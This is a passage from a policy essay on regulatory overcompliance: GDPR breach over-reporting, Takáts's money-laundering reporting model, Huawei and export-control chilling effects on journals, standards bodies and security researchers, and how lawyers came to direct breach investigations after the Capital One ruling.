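DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026), an annual review by an international law firm, describes several recent rulings on such claims. The EU's highest court decided in September 2025 that fear or annoyance can count as damage if the claimant proves it. The English Court of Appeal held, in a case about pension statements posted to old addresses, that a claim needs no minimum level of seriousness and that a well-founded fear of misuse is enough. But the Irish Supreme Court said that awards for distress alone would be "very, very modest".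 Modest awards can still become expensive for a company when thousands of customers bring a claim together.

In the earlier inequality for reporting duties, the expected follow-on liability *L* is close to zero for a trivial breach but may be large for the theft of a customer database. A company could therefore report every lost letter but hesitate to report a stolen database. Counts of reports can't show whether this happens, because they exclude serious breaches that nobody reports.

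### Comparing countries

During the same early period, Britain averaged 1,276 reports a month, France 307, Italy 170 and Spain 94. The GDPR set the same threshold, deadline and maximum fines in all four countries, so the text of the law can't explain the thirteenfold gap between Britain and Spain. British organizations may have expected stricter enforcement, known more about the duty, suffered more attacks or found the ICO easier to contact.

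The gap may mean that British organizations reported too much or that Spanish ones reported too little. To find out which, someone would have to sample known breaches in each country, judge which ones met the threshold, and check which ones the organizations had reported. The share of cases that regulators closed doesn't answer the question. Regulators in Ireland, Portugal and Spain had closed fewer than 10 per cent of their cases, seemingly mainly because they had fallen behind.

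Countries still differ widely in how many breaches they report. According to Compliance Hub Wiki, the Netherlands recorded 39,773 reports in the year to January 2026 and Germany 34,467, although Germany has more than four times as many people. National law had required Dutch organizations to report breaches since 2016, so they may be more used to it. Liechtenstein had the second-highest number of reports per head, after the Netherlands, but its population is about 40,000, so its rate represents only about 70 reports.

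### Whether the problem faded

Dipple-Johnstone expected over-reporting to be a problem of "the early months". The ICO planned to discourage it as everyone became more familiar with the threshold. If guidance worked, the share of reports that didn't meet the threshold should have fallen, but the later figures mostly count all reports, whether or not they met it.

The ICO began to catch up in December 2018, when it started closing more cases each month than it received. Across Europe, however, the number of reports didn't fall back. DLA Piper's survey, which covers the European Economic Area and Britain, found that after several years on a plateau, the daily average rose from 363 reports to 443 in the year to January 2026, passing 400 for the first time. The plateau could mean that organizations had learned the reporting threshold, or that they had settled into a habit of reporting everything.

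The recent rise is also hard to interpret. DLA Piper says the cause isn't clear, but suggests more cyberattacks, more media attention and new EU laws with their own reporting duties. The firm also had to extrapolate, because many countries supplied data for only part of the year and some publish none. Irish Legal News' *Ireland at centre of GDPR enforcement in Europe* notes that Irish reports rose by 3 per cent while the European average rose by 22 per cent.

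The regulators' own views are better evidence than these totals. Clifford Chance (2026), another law firm, writes that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, both supported a proposal to require fewer breach reports. But they opposed a narrower definition of personal data in the same package, as White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Since they wanted fewer reports without a general loosening of the GDPR, they probably don't find many of the reports useful. Overreporting therefore seems to have lasted well beyond the early months, though it may have decreased.

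### How extra reports lose their value

Extra reports do harm mainly when a regulator can't immediately tell which ones matter. Takáts built the "crying wolf" model of bank reporting to show what happens in that case.

The model covers a single money transfer. The bank pays to monitor it and receives a high or low signal, which suggests whether the transfer is money laundering but is sometimes wrong. The bank then decides whether to file a report. The government sees only whether the bank filed one, and chooses how thoroughly to investigate. If it uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank.

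Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 transfers are laundering and the signal is right 90 per cent of the time. The signal will be high for 90 of the laundering transfers and 90 of the 900 legitimate ones. If a bank reports only these 180 transfers, half of its reports are right, and only 10 of the 820 unreported transfers are laundering. The government therefore concentrates on the reports. If it has a 41 per cent chance of exposing laundering in a reported transfer and a 1 per cent chance in an unreported one, it will catch about 37 of the 100 laundering transfers.

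Each report costs the bank $100. When the signal is low, the chance that the transfer is laundering and that the government will find out is 10/820 × 1/100, or 1 in 8,200. If the fine is below $820,000, the expected penalty for not reporting a low-signal transfer is less than $100, so the bank doesn't report it. If the fine is higher, the bank saves money by reporting even the transfers it considers innocent, so it reports all 1,000.

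The government then learns from a report only that a transfer has a 10 per cent chance of being laundering, which it already knew. It can't tell which transfers to concentrate on, and investigating every one thoroughly isn't worth the cost. Under Takáts's formulas, its chance of exposing any one laundering transfer is 8.2 per cent. It catches about 8 of them, the same number as if there were no fines and the bank reported nothing. This is worse than having no fines, because the bank has paid for monitoring and paperwork that had no benefit.

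A fine can also be too small. If monitoring costs the bank $27 per transfer, the bank won't monitor at all unless the fine is above $50,000. In this example, fines between $50,000 and $820,000 produce useful reports. Takáts also concluded, counterintuitively, that the fine should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The government investigates more when the harm is greater, so it is already riskier for the bank not to report.

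Takáts cites American figures in which annual filings by banks and similar institutions grew by an average of about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and about 45,000 between 2001 and 2004, but prosecutions peaked in 1999. In 2005 the Treasury agency that collects the reports worried that banks had come to see filing more reports as the way to avoid scrutiny, "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

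An Italian study, *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019), found a different pattern. It used confidential data from the Bank of Italy and the country's anti-laundering authority to compare banks before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authorities then took some action against them, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is better evidence than the American trends because the study separates the effect of inspections from changes that affected all banks. The result is consistent with Takáts's model, in which pressure improves reporting until the penalty passes a certain point, which Italian banks had apparently not reached.

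Data breach reporting fits the model only partly. A breach report describes what happened, and the organization can add to it later, so the regulator learns much more than the fact that someone filed. If it has time to read the reports, it can usually tell a lost letter from a stolen database. The main harm from over-reporting is therefore likely to be delay. In June 2019 Pinsent Masons warned that the ICO's backlog might make organizations wait longer for final decisions.

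### The proposal to raise the threshold

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 33 in its Digital Omnibus package of amendments. An organization must currently report a breach unless it is "unlikely to result in a risk", but under the proposal it would have to report only a breach "likely to result in a high risk" (LexBlog, 2025). If an organization can't tell how serious a breach is, it has to report it under the present rule but could stay silent under the new one. The proposal would also extend the deadline from 72 to 96 hours.

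The extra day probably matters less than the threshold. White & Case (2026) quotes a lawyer, Hickman, who welcomed the extra day but expected it to make very little difference for most companies, because first reports are necessarily general and the details take much longer to collect. Member state governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, still argued about the deadline. According to the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note by the country chairing the talks, the first drafts kept 72 hours because, with a higher threshold, companies would mainly have to report the breaches for which speed matters most. In June the chair changed the draft to 96 hours after several governments asked for more simplification.

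The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the Council's agreed position on the whole package on 21 October 2026. The Council wants each country to have its own entry point for incident reports, whereas the Commission had proposed a single one for the whole EU, according to the Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Negotiations can begin only when the European Parliament also has a position, and in late October it had none. Its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR changes, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that scores them on privacy. The old threshold and the 72-hour deadline still apply until the two institutions agree on a text.

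The new threshold would very likely reduce over-reporting, but it could also encourage withholding. An organization must already tell the people affected when a breach poses a "high risk" to them. Today it can report a doubtful breach to the regulator without conceding that the risk is high, and so without having to notify its customers. If both duties began at the same point, an organization that reported to the regulator would usually be admitting that its customers must be told too, and some of them might sue. A company in doubt would then have a reason to call the risk moderate and tell nobody. Regulators would also see fewer of the small breaches that can reveal a weakness before it causes serious harm.

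### The 125-question form

The package would also introduce a common form for breach reports, because national regulators now ask for different things. The EDPB published a 125-question draft for consultation in June 2026. Pinsent Masons' *GDPR data breach notification template criticisms ‘legitimate’, says expert* describes the objections of Insurance Europe, which represents national insurance associations. Insurance Europe called the draft "excessively lengthy and granular" and asked the EDPB to keep only the questions that Article 33 strictly requires. It also wanted the form to make clear that an organization can file what it knows within 72 hours and send the rest later.

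Insurers have to fill in such forms, so they would prefer a short one. Wouter Seinen, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, nevertheless thought the criticism was fair. He supported a common form, which should help regulators sort reports by urgency, but wanted prominent "unknown" and "under investigation" options, space for free text, and a way to report many similar incidents together. The regulators have a reason to ask detailed questions, since Dipple-Johnstone complained about reports with almost nothing in them.

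A long form works like the reporting fee Takáts proposed for banks, except that it takes staff time instead of money, and it might discourage trivial reports. But the government could return the money from a fee to the banks, while organizations can't recover the hours they spend on a form. The form also takes the most time when a breach is complicated, and it takes that time from the people trying to contain the breach. Shorter questions for minor incidents would avoid some of these problems, but they would also make minor reports easier to file.

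### Health data that stayed in Europe

The GDPR reverses the incentive for transfers abroad. A European hospital may send identifiable patient data to a country whose protections the Commission has formally accepted. For other countries, it normally needs a safeguard such as a contract in the Commission's standard terms, and it must check that the data will have protection "essentially equivalent" to that in the EU. Regulators read the exceptions narrowly, including the one for patients who explicitly consent after learning of the risks. An unlawful transfer falls in the higher tier of fines, up to €20 million or 4 per cent of turnover.

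The best-known research case is a long-running study of the genetics of type 2 diabetes by Finnish and American scientists. After the GDPR took effect, Finland's National Institute for Health and Welfare stopped sending data to its American partner, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), because the NIH could not give the guarantees the Finnish institute thought the law required. As a federal agency, the NIH had trouble accepting standard terms that would subject it to European audits and courts.

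The Finnish institute seems to have refused mostly because the law called for a contract that the NIH would not sign. The institute was giving up a collaboration it valued, so the refusal is hard to see as a pretext. Fear of a fine doesn't explain it well, because Finland has exempted its public authorities from GDPR fines since 2019. Caution may have affected how the institute read the exceptions. A bolder institution might have relied on patients' consent, but it would have had to defend routine transfers under an exception that regulators consider unsuitable for them. This case is weak evidence of overcompliance compared with the American hospitals that turned down requests HIPAA clearly allowed.

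The penalties for commercial transfers show that the legal risk was real. In 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion, still the largest GDPR fine, for sending Europeans' data to the United States. Meta had used the Commission's standard terms, but the regulator found that these did not make up for weaknesses in American law on government surveillance. In April 2025 the same regulator fined TikTok €530 million over transfers to China. DLA Piper describes this as the first transfer decision about remote access rather than storage. The decision matters to researchers because a hospital that keeps its data on a European server but lets foreign scientists analyse them from abroad may still be making a transfer.

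A hospital lawyer who read about these cases might well advise against sharing anything, even though nine of the ten largest GDPR fines went to big technology companies and the finding against Meta depended on American law as it then stood. In July 2023 the Commission accepted new American safeguards and approved transfers to companies certified under the Data Privacy Framework. American universities and federal agencies generally can't join, so their European partners still need a contract or an exception. But the new limits on surveillance also protect data sent under a contract, so refusing to share is harder to justify than it was in 2020. A challenge to the framework failed in the EU's General Court in September 2025, and the challenger has appealed.

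To tell whether European institutions refuse to share data out of caution or because the law forbids it, researchers would need to find institutions that answered the same request for similar data differently, as researchers did with American hospitals under HIPAA. A British statute of 2025 may offer another test, because it replaces the requirement of "essentially equivalent" protection with one of protection "not materially lower" than Britain's own. If British hospitals start to share data with partners that comparable EU hospitals still refuse, the stricter standard was probably part of the obstacle. If British hospitals keep refusing too, the cause is more likely to be habit, paperwork or a general fear of getting it wrong.

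## Export controls: universities, standards bodies and security researchers

Individual researchers who violate American export law can go to prison, whereas the GDPR's fines fall mostly on institutions. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover "dual-use" technology, which has both civil and military uses, and the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military technology. Under either, a person may need a licence before sharing certain technical information with a foreigner, even in conversation with a colleague in the same laboratory.

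### How a conversation can be an export

Hardy (2004), in *Export Controls and Universities*, explains that under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) a person can "release" technology by letting a foreign national inspect equipment, by discussing it, or by applying American know-how abroad. A release inside the United States counts as an export to the recipient's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export.

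Commerce and State sometimes determine a person's home country differently. According to the National Academies' *Optimizing the Nation's Investment in Academic Research* (2016), Commerce uses the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, while State considers the country of birth and every current citizenship. Commerce therefore treats a physicist born in Iran who has become a French citizen as French, but State may treat the same physicist as Iranian. Neither set of rules treats American citizens, permanent residents or refugees as foreign.

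Whether a conversation needs a licence depends on the technology, the listener's nationality and employer, and what the listener will do with the technology. Much university research needs no licence because of the fundamental research exclusion. President Reagan set out the principle in a 1985 directive, which says the government should classify federally funded research if it wants to keep the results secret, and otherwise leave them unrestricted as far as possible. The current Commerce rule, quoted in Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), exempts research in science, engineering or mathematics if researchers ordinarily publish the results and share them broadly, and have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons.

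A Chinese doctoral student at an American university can normally work without an export licence on a project whose results the team intends to publish. If a corporate sponsor gains the right to block publication, the student may need a licence to do the same work.

The exclusion protects the results of research more clearly than the process. According to the National Academies, the government does not extend it to the instruments and components that researchers use. A large university may own 100,000 instruments and often has to decide for itself which ones the rules control. If an infrared sensor is controlled, the university can keep some foreign students away from it, apply for a licence or use a worse sensor.

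In 2004 the EAR defined the "use" of an item as its operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul *and* refurbishing, and Commerce was considering changing "and" to "or", according to Hardy. Under the existing definition, a university could argue that an operating manual alone taught a student too little to count, but the manual would be enough if the wording changed to "or".

The National Academies describe a "chilling atmosphere" around heavily controlled fields such as space research, where some researchers and universities had given up projects rather than deal with licensing. They concede that such cases are difficult to document and give no count. Dropping a project because a licence would take too long isn't necessarily overcautious, since the rule does cause that delay.

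Stanford's director of export compliance told Axios (*Trump administration's proposed export controls could hinder tech research*) that Stanford, Harvard and MIT do not accept export-controlled work at all, so that every student can take part in research whatever their citizenship. A university with that aim would have reason to adopt the policy even if the penalties were small.

### The risk to individuals

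The best-known prosecution is that of John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee. According to the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, Roth was lecturing in China in 2006 and needed the latest draft of a conference paper. The hotel's internet connection was poor, so he asked a student to email the draft to a Chinese professor hosting the visit. Several pages contained data from a project the US Air Force had funded, and Roth was sentenced to four years in prison.

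Roth's conduct looks worse in the trial record than in the Centre's account, which presents it as a routine academic act without apparent malice. The university's export control officer had warned Roth about the project, and the jury convicted Roth of conspiracy and fraud as well as illegal exports. Prosecutors also had to prove that Roth knew the conduct was unlawful. A researcher who honestly misreads a vague rule is therefore much less likely to go to prison than the Centre's account suggests, though the government can impose civil fines without proving intent.

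Even a small chance of prison may stop an engineer from answering a foreign colleague's question, because an employer can't serve a prison sentence for the engineer the way it can pay a fine.

### Huawei and the journal reviewers

On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department added the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei and 68 of its affiliates to the Entity List, which names organizations the department considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. From then on, anyone sending Huawei an item "subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations), including technical information, needed a licence. The listing did not mention scientific journals or technical standards.

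The first prominent reaction came from IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a New York-based professional society that publishes journals and develops standards such as Wi-Fi. On 22 May IEEE told its volunteers that Huawei employees could attend open conferences and submit papers, but could not see other people's manuscripts until IEEE had accepted them, which effectively barred them from serving as peer reviewers. It also decided that a listed company could not order an IEEE mug for shipment from the United States. It warned that even an email or a conversation could be an export, and that violations could lead to large fines or prison.

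Eleven days later, IEEE (2019) reversed its position and allowed Huawei employees to serve as editors and peer reviewers, because that work fell within the EAR's exemption for published information. Moura (2019) said in *A message from the IEEE President* that IEEE had acted quickly to protect its volunteers from legal risk, and had changed its guidance after seeking clarification from the government.

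IEEE's original restriction was broader than the law required. The EAR exempts manuscripts submitted for publication, and the exemption expressly covers sending them to foreign journal editors and reviewers. IEEE's first statement quoted the neighbouring clause, on conference organizers, but did not apply the one on reviewers. We see little evidence that IEEE was using the law as a pretext, because excluding reviewers left it with fewer of them and angered its members. The government's clarification came at the same time as the members' protests, so we can't be sure that the clarification alone would have changed the policy.

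American officials had caused a similar problem before. In October 2003 the Treasury office that administers sanctions advised that even minimal help to users in embargoed countries could be a prohibited service. The question arose because an American engineering journal edited articles by authors from those countries. Until the following April, a journal that stopped editing such articles was following official advice. Hardy reports that the office then exempted peer review and copy-editing, but not substantial rewriting.

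### Huawei and technical standards

Standards work was harder to classify. Engineers from competing companies meet to agree on specifications so that, for example, one firm's phone can connect to another firm's network. Much of the discussion happens in open meetings, but engineers also settle disagreements in corridors and small groups, where they may explain unpublished technology.

By June 2019, Intel, Qualcomm, InterDigital and the South Korean carrier LG Uplus had restricted employees' informal conversations with Huawei, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *Some big tech firms cut employees' access to Huawei, muddying 5G rollout* (Dave and Prentice, 2019). The US Commerce Department had not banned contact. Doug Jacobson, an export lawyer in Washington, called such bans "excessive" because the law restricted technology transfers, not communication. Several workers at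 smaller telecoms companies said they had received no such instructions.

The caution also led one of the chairmen at a meeting of 3GPP, the group that writes mobile network standards, to say that the group would document more of the usual "offline" conversations in public notes. Outsiders could then read conversations that would otherwise have been private, though the engineers probably said less in them.

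*Standards bodies ask for clarity on Huawei interactions* (Hill, 2019) quotes a letter in which more than two dozen American standards organizations asked the Commerce Department for an exemption. Some consortia had suspended Huawei's membership, and others had limited the company to non-technical activities.

Within a week of the listing, Commerce had issued a temporary licence that allowed companies to work with Huawei as necessary to develop 5G standards in a "duly recognized" body. But this made people wonder whether standards work on anything other than 5G was now forbidden. The American National Standards Institute, which coordinates American standards, argued that open standards work had never needed a licence. It relied on guidance from the Treasury's sanctions office in 2012 and 2015, but that office doesn't administer the EAR.

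In August 2019 Commerce dropped the 5G provision, saying the existing rules already allowed such work, and posted an advisory opinion on the subject. Ten months later it withdrew the opinion and issued a formal rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release of "Technology" to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020), which it had to revise twice.

| Rule | Time since the listing | What it allowed | What it left out |
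|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 13 months | Sharing low-level technology with Huawei in a formal standards organization | Software, other listed companies and some consortia |
| September 2022 | 40 months | Sharing with any company on the Entity List, including software and some cryptography | Licence requirements based on other parts of the EAR |
| July 2024 | 62 months | The same material, now outside the EAR altogether, including work on standards already published | More sensitive technology |

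The 2020 rule left gaps in both the organizations and the companies it covered. Andy Updegrove, a lawyer who had represented more than 150 standards organizations, told Reuters, in a report carried by TechCentral, that some consortia might not meet the rule's definition of a standards organization. Participants could now talk to Huawei, but they might still break the law by talking to another listed company at the same meeting, and they often didn't know who employed everyone in the room.

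Nokia, the Finnish equipment maker, stopped technical work with the O-RAN Alliance in 2021 because some of the alliance's Chinese members were on the American list and Nokia feared penalties. TechRadar's *Nokia resumes work with the O-RAN Alliance* reports that Nokia returned the following month, after the alliance made changes. Nokia gained nothing obvious from staying away, since most of the operators in the alliance were its customers.

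The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* (2022) extended the permission to every listed company. But Commerce had meanwhile added more than 400 organizations to the list under other provisions of the EAR, and the new permission did not override those provisions. One organization commented that its legal department would probably forbid it to attend any meeting where a listed company might be present. The 2024 rule removed most of the remaining doubt by taking the activity out of the EAR. The Technology Trade Regulation Alliance, an industry group, still told Commerce that the exclusion covered too few kinds of technology, as Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported.

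### How much was lost, and whether the caution was reasonable

The Commerce Department eventually accepted that its rules had reduced sharing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) wrote that American companies facing uncertainty "stopped sharing information and data in international standards bodies". This is stronger evidence than the industry letters, because an enforcement agency usually has little reason to admit that its controls backfired. However, the agency relied heavily on industry comments and gave no figures for missed meetings or withheld proposals. Six senators had made the same complaint in April 2020, according to RCR Wireless' *Commerce Department issues rule to allow standards work with Huawei*.

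*Who steps into the void* examines the effects more systematically, tracking the proposals of 67 other companies across 535 meetings of 3GPP during the sanctions. A company gained influence if it had the technology to replace one of the parties that the sanctions had separated, or if it could pass information between them. This supports the view that the sanctions disrupted working relationships, but the study does not measure how much information went unshared.

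Some of the withheld information may have concerned security flaws. One commenter on the 2022 rule said, without giving an example, that it lost the chance to receive urgent information about cyber incidents and vulnerabilities when its activities fell outside the definition of standards work. Another warned that large listed companies might keep flaws they discovered to themselves if the rules shut them out of a standards group. Both commenters wanted a wider exemption.

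The caution was more reasonable in some settings than in others. A company that pulled its engineers out of a meeting open to everyone was probably overcomplying, since the EAR already exempted information shared at open gatherings. Banning corridor talk about unpublished designs was a fair reading of the law, because the exemption for published information did not clearly cover such designs. It was doubtful whether that exemption covered consortia, because the EAR's definition of "published" requires that people be free to pass the information on. One commenter on the 2022 rule pointed out that many consortia give their standards away, but many standards groups forbid copying or redistributing them.

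Fear of liability also explains the companies' conduct better than pretext does. By staying silent, they gave up influence over standards that their own products would have to follow. Some of them competed with Huawei and might have welcomed its exclusion, but that doesn't explain why they stopped their own engineers from contributing.

### Intrusion software and security research

A second dispute began with the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of about forty countries that coordinates export controls. Its members include the United States and most of the European Union, but not China. In December 2013 they added controls connected with "intrusion software", after reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments. They defined the term roughly as software that evades a device's monitoring tools or defeats its protections to take data or make the device run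 outside instructions.

The controls covered the systems that produce, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. The drafters apparently hoped to restrict companies that sold spyware without restricting ordinary research. But a researcher who finds a flaw in a phone often writes a small program to prove that an attacker could exploit it, then explains to the manufacturer how the program works. That explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software.

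Published information was exempt, but responsible researchers usually keep a flaw secret until the manufacturer has fixed it. The exemption therefore clearly protected researchers who disclosed a flaw to everyone, including attackers, but not those who privately warned a foreign manufacturer.

In May 2015 Commerce published a draft rule to carry out the agreement. It would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada, and Commerce proposed to refuse most applications for products that included or supported "zero-day" exploits, which use flaws the manufacturer doesn't yet know about. The rule also covered deemed exports, so a security company might have needed a licence before two of its employees could discuss a flaw in an American office. Commerce received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. It promised a new draft that summer and never adopted the 2015 version.

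Some researchers withdrew anyway. Hewlett-Packard dropped its sponsorship of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo that November, where it would have bought newly discovered flaws from contestants and reported them to the manufacturers. It cited the difficulty of getting export licences in time. The American draft was not in force, but Hewlett-Packard's reading of the text was reasonable, because Japan had already adopted the controls and the flaws would have crossed borders before anyone published them.

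Grant Wilcox, a student at Northumbria University in England, left some exploits out of a dissertation published the same year and gave the Wassenaar controls as one reason. That looks more like overcompliance, because openly published work was exempt, though the university's ethics rules also played a part. These two cases show that the controls affected real decisions, but not how many flaws went unreported.

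The United States asked the other members to change the text, and in December 2017, four years after adopting the original text, they exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". The United States issued its own version almost four years later, in October 2021, and it came into force in March 2022 with the exemptions included. American researchers therefore never had to follow the 2015 draft at home, but the earlier text could apply to them when they worked in a country that had adopted it.

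### The case for broad controls

A country can't take back technical knowledge once a rival has it. If the Commerce Department controlled only finished products and written designs, an engineer could still explain in conversation the technology that the company wasn't allowed to ship. Elsa Kania of the Center for a New American Security told Axios that China acquires technology by legal and illegal means and often exploits gaps in American law. Her colleague Paul Scharre argued that controls can preserve an American lead where the technology is hard to copy.

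The government also had reasons for singling out Huawei. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Restrictions on Huawei Technologies* notes that the Justice Department charged the company with financial fraud and sanctions violations in 2019, before Commerce listed it. In a letter to Futurewei, an American company with ties to Huawei, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) alleged that Huawei had captured important standards organizations to promote Beijing's vision of internet control. If that is true, losing some of the contact was beneficial. But the allegation also gives American engineers a reason to attend standards meetings, since Huawei's influence grows when they stay away.

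Commerce likewise judged, in both 2022 and 2024, that losing American influence over standards threatened national security more than sharing low-level technology with listed companies did. It did not extend that judgement to advanced technology, where one disclosure could matter far more.

Universities have had serious violations too. Wentong Cai, a graduate student at Iowa State University, used university letterhead to try to get military-grade sensors that a cousin would smuggle to China. The supplier was an undercover agent, and Cai went to prison for 18 months, according to the United States Studies Centre. The fundamental research exclusion never covered equipment, so the case supports enforcing the existing rules more than narrowing the exclusion.

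### Proposals to narrow the research exclusion

The exclusion was still in force in March 2026, when Mayer Brown described "cracks" in it. Most recent proposals would leave the Commerce Department's definition unchanged and restrict research through conditions on federal funding. The Protecting American Research and Talent Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in September 2025, would bar the government from funding fundamental research in collaboration with certain foreign institutions, including any Chinese university that does research in support of national defence.

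Another proposal would have made universities identify researchers who worked on export-controlled items for the Pentagon, track them after they left, and report any later work with certain foreign organizations. Congress left it out of the defence act for 2026. In November 2025 the White House science office asked for ideas on protecting sensitive research without overburdening researchers.

Supporters can point to specific collaborations. In February 2026 two committee chairmen wrote to NASA and the FBI about a Stanford professor who, according to a House investigation, had worked on NASA-funded research with a scientist at a Chinese university, possibly in breach of the law. The professor also held a post at a research centre on the Entity List. The letters said that 31 of about 58 papers on which the professor acknowledged Department of Energy support were joint work with that centre.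 These are allegations, and joint publication alone doesn't show that anyone shared controlled technology.

Conditions on funding could make universities more cautious even if the export rules stay the same, because a university could lose a grant over a project that needs no licence. Mayer Brown also warns that universities that break the new conditions could face claims under the False Claims Act, which lets private whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. A university that is unsure about a Chinese partner could avoid both risks by ending the collaboration. Mayer Brown sells advice on these rules, and its warning is a forecast that doesn't show whether universities have pulled back.

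The same distinctions would apply to AI safety findings. A laboratory that publishes a method for detecting deception in a model can discuss the published method with researchers anywhere. It may not be free to discuss an unpublished finding, especially one that reveals how a controlled model works or how to defeat its safeguards. If the laboratory treats the finding as proprietary, the research exclusion doesn't apply, and an employee might need a licence to explain it to a colleague from certain countries. The 2024 standards rule would help only if the discussion served a standard that someone had published or meant to publish, and the technology was of a low enough level. Like the phone researcher in 2015, an AI researcher could find it legally easier to publish a dangerous flaw than to warn a foreign developer privately.

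## Internal investigations: data breaches and Meta's research on children

The engineers who stopped talking to Huawei withheld what they knew, but a company that fears a lawsuit can go further and avoid recording what it learns about its own failures. In the United States, people who sue a company can demand its relevant documents before trial, in a stage called discovery, and a frank internal report may be their best evidence. Companies that have suffered data breaches are the clearest examples. Meta's research on how its products affect children is a more disputed case, because the company may have had other reasons for keeping quiet.

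### How lawyers came to direct technical investigations

After a breach, a company has to find out how the intruder got in, what they took and how to prevent another attack. It usually needs an outside forensic firm for this, but it often calls a lawyer first, who then hires the firm and directs its work. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) cites industry figures showing that lawyers coordinated the response to more than 4,000 incidents in 2018. Outside lawyers directed 49 per cent of the investigations that CrowdStrike, a large security company, carried out in 2020.

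Companies put lawyers in charge of internal investigations mainly to gain legal privilege. Attorney-client privilege protects communications with lawyers and with experts the lawyers need in order to give legal advice. Work-product protection covers material prepared for litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts, so plaintiffs can usually still get the server logs. But a report that explains the logs and identifies which defences failed would save them much of the work of proving negligence.

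Insurers encouraged the practice. The first breaches that companies had to disclose mostly involved personal data, and lawsuits were among the largest costs, so insurers wanted a lawyer involved from the start. They kept this arrangement for ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, although those attacks lead to fewer lawsuits. One investigator said many of the emergency numbers on cyber insurance policies go directly to a law firm.

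Hiring a lawyer doesn't guarantee protection, because courts ask why the investigation took place. Nearly every company would investigate a breach to repair its systems, even if nobody could sue. Judges decide whether the legal purpose was the main one by looking at who hired, supervised and paid the forensic firm, what the firm wrote and who read the results. Lawyers therefore have a reason to make the investigation look as much like legal work as possible, even if that makes it less useful to the engineers.

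### The Capital One ruling

In 2019 an intruder stole the personal data of about 100 million customers of Capital One, an American bank. The bank had used the forensic firm Mandiant since 2015, and a January 2019 contract already provided for Mandiant to investigate any incident and write a report. After the breach Capital One hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton. The three companies then signed a new agreement for the same services, except that Mandiant would take instructions from Debevoise and deliver its report to the law firm.

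Customers sued and asked for the report. In May 2020, a magistrate judge ordered Capital One to produce it, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia upheld the order the following month in *In re Capital One*. Capital One easily showed that a lawsuit was likely when Mandiant began work. To withhold the report, it also had to show that Mandiant would not have written essentially the same report without the prospect of a lawsuit. It failed to do so because its old and new contracts with Mandiant described the same work.

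Capital One's accounting also weakened its claim. The bank had paid Mandiant's retainer as a "business critical" expense and the later bills from its cybersecurity budget, then relabelled those payments as legal costs. The law firm Willkie (2020) notes that about fifty employees, four federal regulators and an accounting firm had received the report. Several of the facts that weakened the bank's claim would also have made the investigation more useful. Mandiant already knew the client, and many people who could act on its findings had received them.

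The plaintiffs received the report under a protective order that limited how they could use it, so the ruling had a narrower effect than publication would have had. But other courts soon reached similar results. Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure* describes a 2021 case, *Wengui*, in which a company's lawyers had commissioned their own report, separate from the one by the company's usual security adviser. The judge still refused to protect the lawyers' report because the company had used it for business purposes. A few months later, in *Rutter's*, another court refused protection partly because the company had only suspected a breach when it hired the investigators, so preparing for a lawsuit could not have been the main purpose of their work.

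Companies can win these disputes. In 2015 a court protected a report on a breach at the retailer Target, which had run one investigation for the payment card companies and another for its lawyers. But the card companies' rules required the first investigation anyway. None of the lawyers Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed ran double investigations to gain privilege, mainly because of the cost.

### Reports that nobody writes

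Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed 69 lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others between 2020 and 2022. They spoke to lawyers from 70 per cent of the law firms that worked with more than two major cyber insurers, and investigators from 65 per cent of the forensic firms with similar ties. They took notes because early participants were uncomfortable being recorded, and later sent all participants a summary of the findings to correct. Interviews can't establish how common a practice is or prove its cause. They are still good evidence here because the lawyers were describing their own instructions, some of which don't reflect well on them.

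None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged forensic firms to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, because the report would have to document "all the screw ups". Several lawyers attributed the lack of reports to the *Capital One* ruling. One said about three-quarters of investigations produced a written report before the ruling, and at least three-quarters did not afterwards. This is one person's estimate, but it compares the same lawyer's practice before and after a change in legal risk.

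When lawyers did allow a report, they usually helped to write it. One told investigators to use "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator remembered arguing for two or three days with lawyers who didn't want the report to call a server vulnerable. The lawyers had some good reasons for editing. Early theories about a breach are often wrong, and investigators sometimes speculate about a company's culture, as in one preliminary report that accused a client of "a pervasive culture of non-compliance".

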